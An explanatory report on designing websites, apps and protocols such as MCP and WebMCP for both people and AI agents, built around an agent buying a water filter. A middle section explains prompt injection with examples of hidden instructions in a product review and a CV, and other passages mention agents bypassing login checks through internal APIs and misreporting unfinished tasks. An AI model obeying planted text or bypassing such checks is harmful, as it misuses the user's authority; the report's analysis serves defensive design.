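# Designing Interfaces and Protocols for Both People and AI Agents

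## What changes when software acts for a person

For decades, designers of operating systems, apps and websites have assumed that a person reads the screen and chooses each click. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal a person has given it, and it now uses the same screens, forms and buttons on that person's behalf. Designing for both people and agents means deciding how an agent reads a page, how it shows whom it is acting for, how much it may do, and how the person keeps control of the result.

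*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the change with a flight booking. On the older web, a traveller visits several travel sites, types in queries, adjusts filters, compares tickets across tabs and books the flight herself. With an agent, she gives one instruction naming a city, a weekend and a budget, and the software does the rest. Such full delegation is perhaps more an ambition than a settled practice, since much of the design work concerns when she should still be involved.

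In this report, the user is the person for whom the agent acts, never the agent itself. The agent operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the service is the website or app on which the agent acts. The operator's role depends partly on where the software runs. *How would AI Agents change the Web platform?* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2025) describes one arrangement in which the model drives a browser on the user's own device, and another in which the model does most of its work on a server and the user's browser only gives it directions. In the server arrangement, the agent needs the user's logged-in state on a machine she does not own in order to use her accounts.

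Web standards also use an older term, "user agent", for any software that deals with websites for a person, mainly browsers. *User Agents* (2026), a note from the architecture group of the W3C, the web's main standards body, counts generative AI systems as user agents when they perform automated actions for a user. It sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty that every user agent owes its user. Neither the W3C nor its members endorse this type of document, so the duties are non-binding expectations.

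One small purchase will serve as the example throughout. A user tells an agent to make a one-time purchase of a replacement water filter from a shop where she has an account, for at most €40 including delivery. The filter costs €34 and delivery €4, so the €38 total is within the limit. But the shop has pre-ticked a subscription box on the page. An agent that checked only the total would leave the box ticked, and the user would get repeat orders that her instruction ruled out.

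### How a website and a device recognise a user

The user logs in to the shop by proving that she holds the account, usually with a password. The shop's server then needs a way to connect her next request with that login, because HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, carries over almost no information from one request to the next. Servers usually do this with a cookie, a short string that the server sends to the browser and the browser sends back. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) gives the example of a session identifier with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The browser returns that string with its later requests, and the server uses it to find the account and treats each request as the user's. *Cookies*, the revised specification that van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) are editing, uses the same example.

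This logged-in state is the session. Under NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's identity guidelines, whoever presents the secret that the service issued at login can continue the session. The guidelines also state that cookies are not authenticators, meaning that a cookie links a request to an earlier login but does not establish who is making the request. Van Kesteren and Hofmann warn that an attacker can move a cookie to another browser even if it is encrypted and signed. Newer techniques make theft harder by tying the session to a cryptographic key on one device, but a key on the user's laptop would presumably work just as well for an agent running on that laptop.

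An open session doesn't prove that the user is present, so NIST requires services to ask for a fresh login from time to time and to end a session after a period of inactivity. But any activity in the session restarts the inactivity timer, including an agent clicking through the shop while the user is away. NIST's guidelines are stricter about access tokens, the credentials an application uses to reach a service on someone's behalf. A service must not take a token alone as a sign that the user is there. When an agent works through the user's browser session instead, the service gets no such warning that she may be absent.

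Phones and computers make a similar assumption about whoever has unlocked them, and add a layer of permissions for apps. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes how every Android app is signed and runs under its own numerical ID, which the core of the system uses to keep its files and processes separate from those of other apps. An app must request access to anything more, such as the camera or the user's location, and the system prompts the user when the access is sensitive. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) describes the underlying rule as consent by several parties, under which an action should happen only if everyone involved agrees, including developers and service providers, and the safe default is to block it. More traditional operating systems focus on what the user may access and don't take those other parties into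 account.

App permissions work less well when the app is an agent. They apply to the app rather than to a particular task, so an agent allowed to read the screen while shopping for water filters can also read a bank statement. A tap on "Allow" counts as consent only if a person made it, and once an agent can operate the screen, the system needs another way to confirm that a person did.

### What sets an agent apart from a script, a browser and a screen reader

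Software has long clicked on people's behalf. A script follows steps that its author wrote in advance, such as opening an address, pressing the button with a certain label, and stopping. If the website moves the button, the script fails or presses the wrong thing, but it will not invent new steps.

A browser waits for the user's commands. It runs code written by strangers, since most pages contain some, but it limits what that code can do. W3C treats this as part of the duty of protection, under which visiting a page should not by itself let the page install software or reach the hardware. A screen reader, which turns the structure of a page into speech or braille for blind users, passes on whatever the page contains, including false and manipulative content, and leaves the user to judge it.

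With an agent, the same program reads the page and decides what to do next. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so it can cope with a moved button that would break a script, but nobody can specify beforehand exactly what it will do. The product descriptions, customer reviews and pop-ups it reads come from people the user did not choose and may have no reason to trust. A browser only has to display a hostile sentence in a review, whereas for an agent that sentence is part of the input that determines its next action. Browsers isolate code from other sites, but this does not help much here, because the sentence is ordinary text and the agent has to read the page to do its job.

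### Authority, and how a program comes to misuse it

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, guards against programs that might go wrong by giving each one only the access its present task needs. To buy the filter, the agent has to search the shop, fill a basket and make one payment of up to €40. It doesn't need to change the user's delivery address or open her email. A session cookie fits this rule badly because it generally gives the agent access to everything in the shop that the user can access.

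Having software act for a person also blurs who did what. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". When an agent works inside the user's session, she is the only principal the shop knows about. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one credential for another, calls this arrangement impersonation, in which the acting party is indistinguishable from the party it acts for. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity and openly represents someone else. The shop's records show an order from the user if the agent buys the filter through her logged-in browser, but an order the agent placed for her if it presents its own credential together with her grant of authority.

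Whether software impersonates a person is a separate matter from how much it is allowed to do. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation credential can be narrow, short-lived or single-use, and a careless delegation could hand over a whole account. The shop therefore has reason to care about both who is acting and how much that party may do. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the internet's standards body, observes that agents increasingly act for people across organisational boundaries, but existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent the acting party.

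A program with well-defined authority can still use it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, gives the classic account of this failure, a story from the computer time-sharing company Tymshare that Hardy called nearly true. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory named SYSX. People who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Someone learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

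Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access there, and refusing the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the rights of the person who started it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. When someone without a program's authority gets the program to use that authority for them, the program is a confused deputy.

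His remedy was the capability, a kind of unforgeable ticket that both names a thing and permits its use. The user would hand over a ticket for her output file, the compiler would hold a separate ticket for its statistics, and a name alone would give no access. Web cookies, which Van Kesteren and Hofmann describe as "ambient authority", separate the name from the permission. The address in a request identifies what to act on, the cookie supplies the permission, and the browser attaches the cookie even when somebody else wrote the address. In NIST's example of cross-site request forgery, a user with her bank open in one window clicks a malicious link in an email. If the bank's site is vulnerable, that click can authorise a large transfer because the request goes out under her session.

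Much like the browser, a shopping agent acts with the user's authority while reading text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, the model treats some of that text as an instruction from its user. For example, someone might hide a line in a review of the water filter telling shopping assistants to order five. The agent reads the review while comparing products and puts five filters in the basket. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives an example from hiring, in which an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction telling the screening model to approve the application.

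*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises against treating prompt injection as a form of code injection, in which a program runs input that it should have treated as data. Many engineers first understood it that way, but the paper prefers to treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it "inherently does not distinguish between" instructions and data. Hardy's compiler is a good comparison, though the agent's case looks worse. An outsider could redirect the compiler's output to the wrong file but could not give it a new purpose, and its programmers could at least find the line of code that used the wrong authority. In an agent, the user's instruction and the stranger's review pass through the same model, and the review can change what the agent is trying to do.

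### The questions that one purchase raises

People who maintain the web's standards have begun to list what is missing. Minutes that W3C (2025) published from a discussion of AI and the web take an agent in front of a shopping site as their case, and raise how users delegate to it, who carries the risk in a transaction, and what duties an agent attached to a browser has. API Evangelist carries an account of a London meeting at which the consortium's architecture group asked how the web should tell humans, bots and agents acting for users apart. For the water filter, the questions come up roughly in this order:

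1. Does the agent work from a picture of the shop's page, from its underlying code, or from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen made for screen readers?
2. Should the shop describe functions such as "add to basket" for agents to call directly, and how far can an agent rely on the description?
3. How does the shop learn which agent has arrived, who operates it and for whom it is acting?
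4. On what grounds should the shop admit the agent, limit it or turn it away?
5. How can the user give it authority for one filter and €40, and nothing beyond that?
6. What can the agent reach on her device while it works, and how does the operating system enclose it?
7. What keeps a hostile review from steering the purchase?
8. When should the agent stop and ask her? The ticked subscription box is one candidate, the payment another.
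9. How does the money move, what record remains of what she authorised, and how does she undo the order if it was wrong?

Designers who work on these questions have two aims. The first is to keep the person able to see and control what happens. Under W3C's duty of honesty, software that acts in ways the user cannot readily observe should show her the sources it relied on, the actions it took and how they turned out. The second is to let the agent act reliably. A shopping agent, for example, should find the right product, complete the order exactly once, and not stall partway through because a button changed colour.

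Sometimes the same work helps both people and agents. In June 2026, Apple's Safari team opposed WebMCP, a proposal for websites to offer functions to agents, arguing that a page which is hard for an agent to use has a gap in its structure. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) approvingly quotes the team's preferred fix, which is to repair the shared layers of the page so that users, assistive technology and agents all benefit. That is plausible for a problem like an unlabelled button, because a screen reader can't tell its user what the button does, and an agent may well be unable to work it out either.

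It is less clear whether shared repairs can settle the other conflicts. If the agent asks the user to approve every step, she keeps full control but still does most of the work she wanted to hand over. If the agent calls an ordering function directly, it can't misread the page, but she loses the chance to watch the order being filled in there and notice the box. Giving the agent her full session lets it continue when something unexpected happens, but also lets it do many things unrelated to ordering a water filter.

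## Choosing how an agent reads and operates software

To buy the water filter, an agent has to convert the shop's page into input a language model can process, choose an action, carry it out and look at the result. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on the user's instruction, the current observation, and all earlier observations and actions. The interface determines what an observation contains and which actions are available. It also determines much of the cost, because model suppliers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) and the agent usually takes in a new observation at every step.

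### Four routes through the shop's page

An agent that works from screenshots gets a picture of whatever the browser is displaying and responds with simulated input, such as typed text or a click at a certain point. It can try this on any software that has a screen, including a shop whose owner has never thought about agents. Screenshots also use fairly few tokens. In *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from four simulated shops, a screenshot took between a third and a fifth of the tokens of an average accessibility tree. But a screenshot leaves out whatever is further down the page or inside a closed menu, so an agent could press the order button without seeing the subscription box. Clicks can also land in the wrong place. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-VL, an open model, worked on a magnified screen,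 it kept calculating positions for the unmagnified one.

The page's code contains much of what a picture leaves out, but also a lot that the agent doesn't need, such as layout instructions and identifiers for the shop's own servers. Lù and colleagues report that the full code of some pages exceeds a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading a page that long at each step of a 20-step task would cost over $40. The browser derives a much shorter version, the accessibility tree, from the same code. On the filter page, it would list a button named "Add to basket" and a checkbox named "Deliver every three months" with the state "checked". The agent picks an element from this list, so it doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click.

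The tree's quality depends on how the page was built. If the shop's developer built the checkbox from generic page elements and never declared it as a checkbox, the tree may include the label but not whether the box is ticked. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Browsing* that agents reading the tree also struggle with content that a page loads late. Windows keeps a similar tree for desktop programs, but an agent needs the operating system's permission to read other programs' windows.

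An agent can also use a conventional programming interface, or API, instead of the page. It sends the shop's server a request for water filters and gets back names and prices as structured data. Song and colleagues describe a task on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, that involved counting one person's changes to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through the list of changes until it used up its 15 steps, whereas three lines of code got the answer from the API. An order sent through an API contains only the fields the agent fills in, so there is no ticked box to overlook, although the shop's server could still apply its own default.

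APIs fail when they lack the function the task needs, when they are poorly documented, or when the service refuses frequent requests. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) argues that agents should jointly discover and share websites' internal APIs instead of waiting for published ones. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent using an internal API with a powerful enough key could bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that protect the user on the page.

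Like an ordinary API, an interface made for agents works through direct calls, but it is designed for a model that discovers it mid-task rather than a programmer who has read the manual. The shop describes functions such as "search products" and "add to basket", along with the inputs each one takes. It can publish them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling functions. NLWeb, which builds on MCP, lets the agent ask a question in plain language and returns products in a vocabulary that many shops share. WebMCP for websites and AppFunctions for Android apps have similar aims. The agent reads very little that it doesn't need, but if the shop offers no function for a step such as choosing a delivery day, the agent has to go back to the page.

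### The proposal for an Agentic Web Interface

Lù and colleagues think researchers have misdirected their effort by training agents to cope with screens designed for users and APIs designed for developers. They propose an Agentic Web Interface, which would show an agent more than a screenshot does but less than the full page code. It might allow the agent more actions than the site's API does, but fewer than a person has. They deliberately offer no prototype because they expect a good design to come from several rounds of work between researchers, website developers and users.

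They give six principles. The interface should follow a standard, serve human users, be safe, give the agent an efficient view of the site, be cheap to host, and be easy for developers to maintain. In the water filter example, the same "add to basket" action would work in every shop. The user could pause the purchase halfway and change it. The shop would withhold her card number from the agent and ask her before anything destructive, such as deleting her account. It would send the agent small product photos or none. If too many agents arrived at once, the shop would queue some of them so that pages stayed fast for people.

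Website owners gain little from making their sites easier for other companies' agents to use, but they do have a reason to offer agents a separate interface. Agents put a heavy load on web pages, and websites defend themselves with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. As agents get better at solving these puzzles, the puzzles get harder and shut out some people. A separate interface might reduce both the load and the need for harder puzzles, provided agents actually use it.

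Lù and colleagues give two reasons why the existing protocol, MCP, is inadequate. The first is that it does not keep track of where the agent is in a task, so an agent that has received a list of white shoes and wants it sorted by price must request the whole list again. This objection seems weak, since a shop's server can store information between calls, as it must for any shopping basket. Their stronger objection is that MCP standardises how an agent calls a function but lets each site name its own functions and inputs, so fetching a file takes an owner and a repository name on GitHub and a project number on GitLab.

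The $40 estimate assumes that the agent reads an enormous page in full at every step, and few designers would build an agent that way. Peeters and colleagues measured an average cost of $0.40 per task when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, read the accessibility tree, and their tasks usually involved several shops. Browsers already produce this tree, so it can provide most of the saving that a new interface promises over raw page code.

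The first objection to the proposal is that developers would have to build everything twice. Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) built a working interface of this kind, called VOIX, and had 16 developers try it. In *Building the Web for Agents*, they acknowledge that keeping features aligned across different ways of using a site adds considerably to the work. If developers neglect the second interface, it becomes out of date. For example, if the shop raises its delivery charge on the page but not in the function, the agent may tell the user the total is €38 when it is €41. Lù and colleagues suggest a translator that turns actions in one interface into actions in the other. This would help, but somebody would have to maintain the translator too. Even Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), who expect screens to become secondary, concede in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* that many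 systems will have to serve both people and agents.

Sceptics can also point out that agents keep getting better at using ordinary screens, so a shop might pay for a second interface that makes no difference a year later. Experiments can test this objection.

### What the experiments found

In 2024, Song and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of browsing and API calls, using GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a map service and other sites. An agent that read the accessibility tree and clicked completed 14.8% of the tasks. An agent restricted to APIs completed 29.2%, and a hybrid that could switch between the two at any step completed 38.9%. The benefit of using an API depended heavily on the API's quality. On GitLab, whose API had 988 documented functions, the success rate was 12.8% by browsing and 43.9% by API. On the forum, the API agent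 completed only 9.4% of the tasks at first, but its score doubled after the researchers wrote 13 missing functions.

Of 100 tasks examined closely, half could not be done with the APIs alone. Hybrid agents avoid this problem but can choose the wrong method. Asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, the hybrid agent clicked through many pages and failed, although one API call would have returned it. These results are old and come from a weak model, so their absolute numbers are a poor guide to agents in 2026. The finding about missing API functions remains more relevant because it depends more on the websites than on the model.

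*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compares four interfaces more directly. Agents on each interface attempted the same 91 shopping tasks in the four WebMall shops, which hold 4,421 real product offers. One agent read ordinary pages as accessibility trees. Another used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching an index of pages crawled in advance rather than the shops themselves. The other two used MCP and NLWeb. Each agent ran with four models, and the table gives the averages. A task counts as complete only if the agent returns exactly the right products or leaves the shop in exactly the right state. F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of returned products that are correct and R is the share of correct products that are returned.

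| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages, as accessibility tree | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Index of crawled pages (RAG) | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP functions | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The other three agents saved a lot of time because the agent on ordinary pages needed 23 steps on average to find search boxes, fill in forms and move between pages. Part of their lead in accuracy probably comes from a better search engine, since they used one that matches products by meaning, while the agent on ordinary pages had to use each shop's own text search. The lead also disappears on harder requests, such as those for vaguely described products, where ordinary pages scored an F1 of 0.63 against 0.59 for MCP. NLWeb's shared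 vocabulary halved the tokens compared with MCP but hardly changed the accuracy, which gives Lù and colleagues' case for standardisation some support, mainly on efficiency.

The choice of search matters less when an agent is adding products to a basket and paying. GPT-5 completed 67% of these 15 tasks on ordinary pages and 93% through MCP. The older GPT-4.1 completed all of them on ordinary pages, so the pages themselves did not prevent agents from completing the tasks. With so few tasks, a few odd failures change the percentages a lot.

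Peeters and colleagues later ran the WebMall tasks on ordinary pages with GPT-5.4, which allows a rough check on whether better models close the gap. Using the setup Steiner and colleagues had used, the accessibility tree and a notepad for tracking products, GPT-5.4 completed every basket and checkout task. It averaged 165 seconds per task, compared with 522 for GPT-5. The sceptics look right about these purchases. But GPT-5.4 found the cheapest suitable product in only 63% of cases, no better than GPT-5, and 165 seconds is still longer than the 94 that GPT-5 took through MCP. The newer runs did not include MCP, so GPT-5.4's speed with direct calls is unknown.

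The same runs compared ways of reading the page. Without the notepad, GPT-5.4 completed 64% of the vague searches using the accessibility tree and 36% using screenshots. On basket and checkout tasks, it completed 100% and 79% respectively. Screenshots used fewer tokens, about 120,000 per task against 148,000, but the agent got lost more often and took longer, needing 31 steps instead of 25. Giving it both improved results on complete purchases, from search to payment, but worsened them on most other tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus failed almost every task with screenshots alone, often because it kept clicking an element that was no longer there. The test software seems to have made the screenshot agents choose a numbered element rather than a position on the page, so a model trained to click on positions might do better.

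Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from screenshots, on 60 everyday Windows tasks in office programs, system settings and the web. It completed 78.3% of them in an average of 325 seconds, while sighted people completed 99.1% in 92 seconds. It often did everything except the last step, such as preparing a PDF but not pressing "Save". In the shop, an agent that made this mistake would fill the basket and report a purchase that never happened. None of these tests used the strongest models of autumn 2026, so they cannot show that the gap persists. They do show that in the spring a capable model still did considerably worse when it had only screenshots to work from.

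### How far accessible design helps agents

The Safari team argues that repairing a page's structure helps both screen readers and agents, and this is true for the name, role and state of each control. Screen reader users and agents also benefit from explicit messages such as "Added to basket". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues observed that blind and low-vision participants listened or looked for such messages before moving on, while the agents that stopped too early did not check for them.

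Buried controls also cause trouble for both people and agents. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent for three weeks of ordinary work in 12 desktop programs. The agent, running on GPT-5, received both a screenshot and the program's accessibility tree, and completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands. In about a fifth of the unsuccessful attempts, it could not find a control behind another menu or dialog. For example, it could set Word's margins to "narrow", but when a participant wanted custom margins, it reported that Word had no such option. The researchers note that blind users can also struggle to find controls that are technically accessible. A complete tree is evidently not enough for blind users or agents if nothing in it shows where to look.

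Screen-reader users and agents have different navigation needs. A screen-reader user hears one item at a time and relies on headings and keyboard shortcuts to skip ahead. An agent can read the whole tree at once and act on any element in it, but every token adds to the bill, so a long page that a practised user skims in seconds may be expensive for an agent to read. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work without a mouse to approximate screen-reader use, and its success rate fell from 78.3% to 41.7%. The blind and low-vision participants completed 84.6% of the same tasks, in a third of the time. The agent could still see the screen, so the experiment tested keyboard navigation, not the value of the tree. The results do suggest that keyboard support, which many blind people need, won't by itself make a program easy for an agent to use.

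Agents can also succeed where blind people cannot. An agent with a screenshot may recognise an unlabelled basket icon by its shape, and the shop's owner, seeing orders come in, may conclude that the page is fine. Another mistake is to give agents a set of functions and leave the page broken for everyone else. Blind people who use agents also need feedback they can follow about what the agent is doing. A sighted person can watch the pointer move and step in, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that current agents give blind users little feedback of this kind.

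None of these experiments directly measured the effect of repairing a website's labels and roles by running the same agents on one site before and after, with nothing else changed. The shared structure may also be getting worse. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) reports that the 2026 WebAIM Million, a yearly survey of the accessibility of popular home pages, found a decline and listed AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor. Automated repair is only a partial solution. In one test across 88 sites, a language model could fix about 70% of the problems, and models' supposed repairs sometimes change a page's meaning.

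### A small shop, a bank and a desktop app

It makes sense for the shop that sells the water filter to spend money on its page first. Real checkboxes, labelled fields and a clear confirmation help blind customers today, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that an agent can already complete a purchase on such a page. A second interface would be faster, but a business with no developers will struggle to keep one up to date. The company behind the shop's software is better placed to build the interface, once for all its customers. The simulated shops in Steiner and colleagues' test ran on WooCommerce, a common shop system, and the MCP servers took their product data directly from its existing API.

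A bank has fewer actions to offer, much more to lose from a wrong click, and staff to maintain a separate interface, so it has good reason to build direct functions for a handful of tasks, such as reading a balance or preparing a transfer. As Wang and colleagues advise, it should document each function's inputs, side effects and possible failures, and whether the agent can safely try again. The bank should not simply open its internal API, because doing so could bypass password checks, as Lù and colleagues point out. It also can't assume that customers want agents to handle their banking yet, since some of the blind participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study would not use the agent for banking at all.

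A desktop app such as a word processor has hundreds of commands, and its maker cannot easily describe them all as functions. The accessibility tree has to come first, because blind users depend on it and it covers the whole program. Direct functions are then most useful for the commands that agents fail to find, such as custom margins. The maker should also plan for interrupted work. In Kodandaram and colleagues' study, the agent completed at least one required step but didn't finish the task for about a third of the commands it was given. A user who can't see the screen needs to know which changes the agent has already made to her document.

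## Declaring the actions an agent may call

Declared actions are the functions that a service describes for agents to call directly. The specifications call them "tools". A shop that publishes them must keep two descriptions of the same purchase accurate, one on the page for the user and one for the agent.

### A WebMCP call from start to finish

WebMCP, still a proposal, lets a web page declare actions in its own code. Part of the idea came from Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon. According to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, Amazon had set up a large MCP server, but few of the company's internal services supported the login scheme that MCP required. Employees were already signed in to those services in their browsers, so Nahas wrote a browser extension that let pages offer functions. WebMCP also runs each action inside the user's existing session.

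The page first registers the action. As Klepper and Beaufort (2026) explain in *Imperative API*, Chrome's reference for developers, a registration needs a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the fields the agent can fill in. It also includes the code to run. The declaration for the water filter might look like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
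  description: "Add a product to the basket. Does not place an order.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      productId: { type: "string" },
      quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1, maximum: 10 },
      maxTotal: {
        type: "number",
        description: "Highest basket total in euros, including delivery."
      },
      subscription: {
        type: "boolean",
        description: "true for repeat deliveries, false for a single order."
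      }
    },
    required: ["productId", "quantity", "maxTotal", "subscription"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: false },
  execute: async (input) => {
    const result = await shop.addToBasket(input); // server checks maxTotal
    shop.showBasket(result.basket);
    return result;
  }
});
```

The browser then offers the action to the agent, along with the page's address and title, as Google's *WebMCP and AI agents* describes. The agent's model reads the names and descriptions to pick an action, then fills in its fields. Here it would send the product's number, a quantity of 1, a limit of 40 and `false` for the subscription.

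The browser passes these values to the `execute` function, which is ordinary page code, like the code that runs when the user presses a button. The function sends a request to the shop's server, the browser attaches the user's session cookie, and the server changes her basket. The function then redraws the basket on the page and returns the result to the agent. This is impersonation, since the server receives the user's cookie and no credential from the agent. The page's code can detect that the call came through a declared action, so the shop could record that an agent added the filter, but not whose agent it was.

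Making `subscription` a required field deals with the pre-ticked box, because the agent has to give a value and the shop's default should never apply. The price limit is less satisfactory because the shop's own server checks it, which protects the user from an unexpected delivery charge but not from a dishonest shop. The shop also learns how much she is prepared to pay. A more cautious design would leave out the limit and return the total, so that the agent could compare it with €40 before ordering.

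The annotations are hints about an action's effects. Klepper and Beaufort describe separate hints for actions that only read, for consequential actions such as a payment, for results that contain strangers' text such as reviews, and for developers' testing tools. In May, when only the read-only hint existed, participants in a meeting discussed whether to mark actions as reversible or as consequential (W3C, 2026). One participant thought the group agreed on "reversible", because people like to undo things while exploring an interface and agents should be able to do the same.

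Chrome's documentation now uses a "consequential" hint. All hints default to false, so if a developer forgets to set this one on a payment, the payment looks harmless, and a browser that uses the hint to decide when to ask the user might not ask. A "reversible" hint would have been safer to forget, because the payment would then have looked irreversible.

A shop with an ordinary HTML form can take a simpler approach by adding a few attributes to the form and letting the browser work out the fields. This declarative version is much less developed. The April 2026 copy of *WebMCP*, the draft specification from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, contained only a note that the section on it still needed to be written.

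### Who supports WebMCP, and who objects

Google has been testing WebMCP in Chrome through an origin trial, which lets websites that sign up use an unfinished feature with real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial for versions 149 to 156 and general release for version 157. In late November, Klepper and Beaufort's reference still linked to the trial while describing additions for versions 159 and 160, so the release appears to have been delayed. The WebMCP draft comes from a W3C community group and is not on the W3C standards track.

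Browser makers disagree about it:

- **Google and Microsoft** are developing the proposal together, as Brosset (2026), of Microsoft's Edge team, emphasises in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*. In May, Google (2026) announced that its Gemini assistant in Chrome would soon support it.
- **Apple** is against it, and its Safari team formally objected on 11 June.
- **Mozilla** has not settled its position. Osman (2026), in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, reports that a Mozilla reviewer proposed a neutral stance in June. Farolino (2026), a Google engineer who edits the specification, wrote in August that Mozilla supported the JavaScript version. In October he was still working on changes to gain its support.

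The W3C's architecture group is also divided. In an interim comment of 26 October, part of the review published as W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), it accepted that browsing by agents can be slow, brittle and expensive and that WebMCP addresses this. It also listed concerns that the developers should deal with before release, but its members did not agree on how serious each one is.

Apple's team would rather repair the page's own structure, and it also doubts that declarations will be as reliable as promised. In *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, Hidde quotes the team's argument that an agent still has to interpret a name and description written in ordinary language, with "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." That is true, but it also applies to buttons, since no browser prevents a button labelled "Add to basket" from also starting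 a subscription.

Supporters reply that improving HTML would lead to the same thing. A commenter in the W3C TAG review, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, argued that if HTML described every action's name, inputs, outputs and side effects, the page would in effect contain a list of declared actions. If it described less, the agent would still have to read the page, act, wait and read again. Farolino adds that many tasks do not resemble forms, such as putting an overlay on a picture in an editor. He also says that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps only through declared actions, even though those apps are known for good accessibility. Farolino is an advocate describing a competitor's product, but if he is right, Apple's practice on its own computers seems inconsistent with its advice for the web.

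Most of the figures that supporters cite come from interested parties. The benchmark company reports that working through the page took 4 to 5 times as long as using WebMCP, and about 5 to 10 times the tokens and cost. The independent comparison of shopping interfaces described earlier, which tested MCP servers rather than WebMCP, found a similar gain in speed but much smaller savings in tokens and cost.

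Farolino also reported about 172 million registrations of JavaScript actions during the trial and about 20,000 of form-based ones. The form-based figure is uncertain, because minutes of the meeting he was following up on record a couple of million. The JavaScript figure may be weak evidence of developers' preferences. If every page load counts as a registration, a few large companies could account for most of the total, and one developer in the same discussion was deploying WebMCP across many shops on Shopify, a platform for online retailers.

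The form-based version would probably be enough for the water filter, because forms are designed for choices like quantity and delivery option. Apple's position is strongest for small shops with simple pages. Shared HTML elements seem much less likely to cover everything in a picture editor or a project planner.

### The same action on a server, in markup and in an app

An MCP server declares actions in a similar format, with a name, a description and an input schema. The agent's program requests the list of actions from the server, then sends a call with the chosen values. But the code runs on the server, so the agent doesn't need an open page. With no browser session to rely on, the server needs its own way to check what the caller may do, usually an access token.

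The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group points out that trust also works differently, because someone usually chooses which MCP server an agent connects to, while any page the user visits can register WebMCP actions. The group considers it misleading to call a page with WebMCP an MCP server, and the architecture group has suggested a new name such as "Tools".

For the water filter, the choice depends on whether the user has the shop open. If she does, and her basket is half full, WebMCP lets the agent continue from there while she watches. If she wants a price check every Monday with her laptop closed, the shop needs a server. Google (2026) acknowledges in its WebMCP overview that an agent must visit a site to find out whether it declares any actions, and that WebMCP is designed primarily for browsing with a person present.

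VOIX, the research system by Schultze and colleagues, puts the declarations in the page's HTML. A `<tool>` element describes an action, and a `<context>` element gives the agent facts about the page's current state, such as the contents of the basket. A Chrome extension collects both and sends them to a model the user has chosen. The agent receives only what the shop has put in these elements, and the shop has no access to the user's conversation with the agent.

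The 16 developers tested VOIX in six teams at a three-day event. After a workshop, each team built a new application, such as a graphic design studio, a fitness planner or a project board. The developers rated VOIX at 72.34 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with an average score of 68. The standard deviation was 14.82, which with 16 people gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64 to 80, so VOIX may be no more usable than average. On a seven-point trust questionnaire, the mean was 5.81 for how well they understood the system and 5.14 for how well it performed. All six teams finished, but they had mentors, prizes and no old code to work around, so a developer adding VOIX to a ten-year-old shopping site would probably find it harder.

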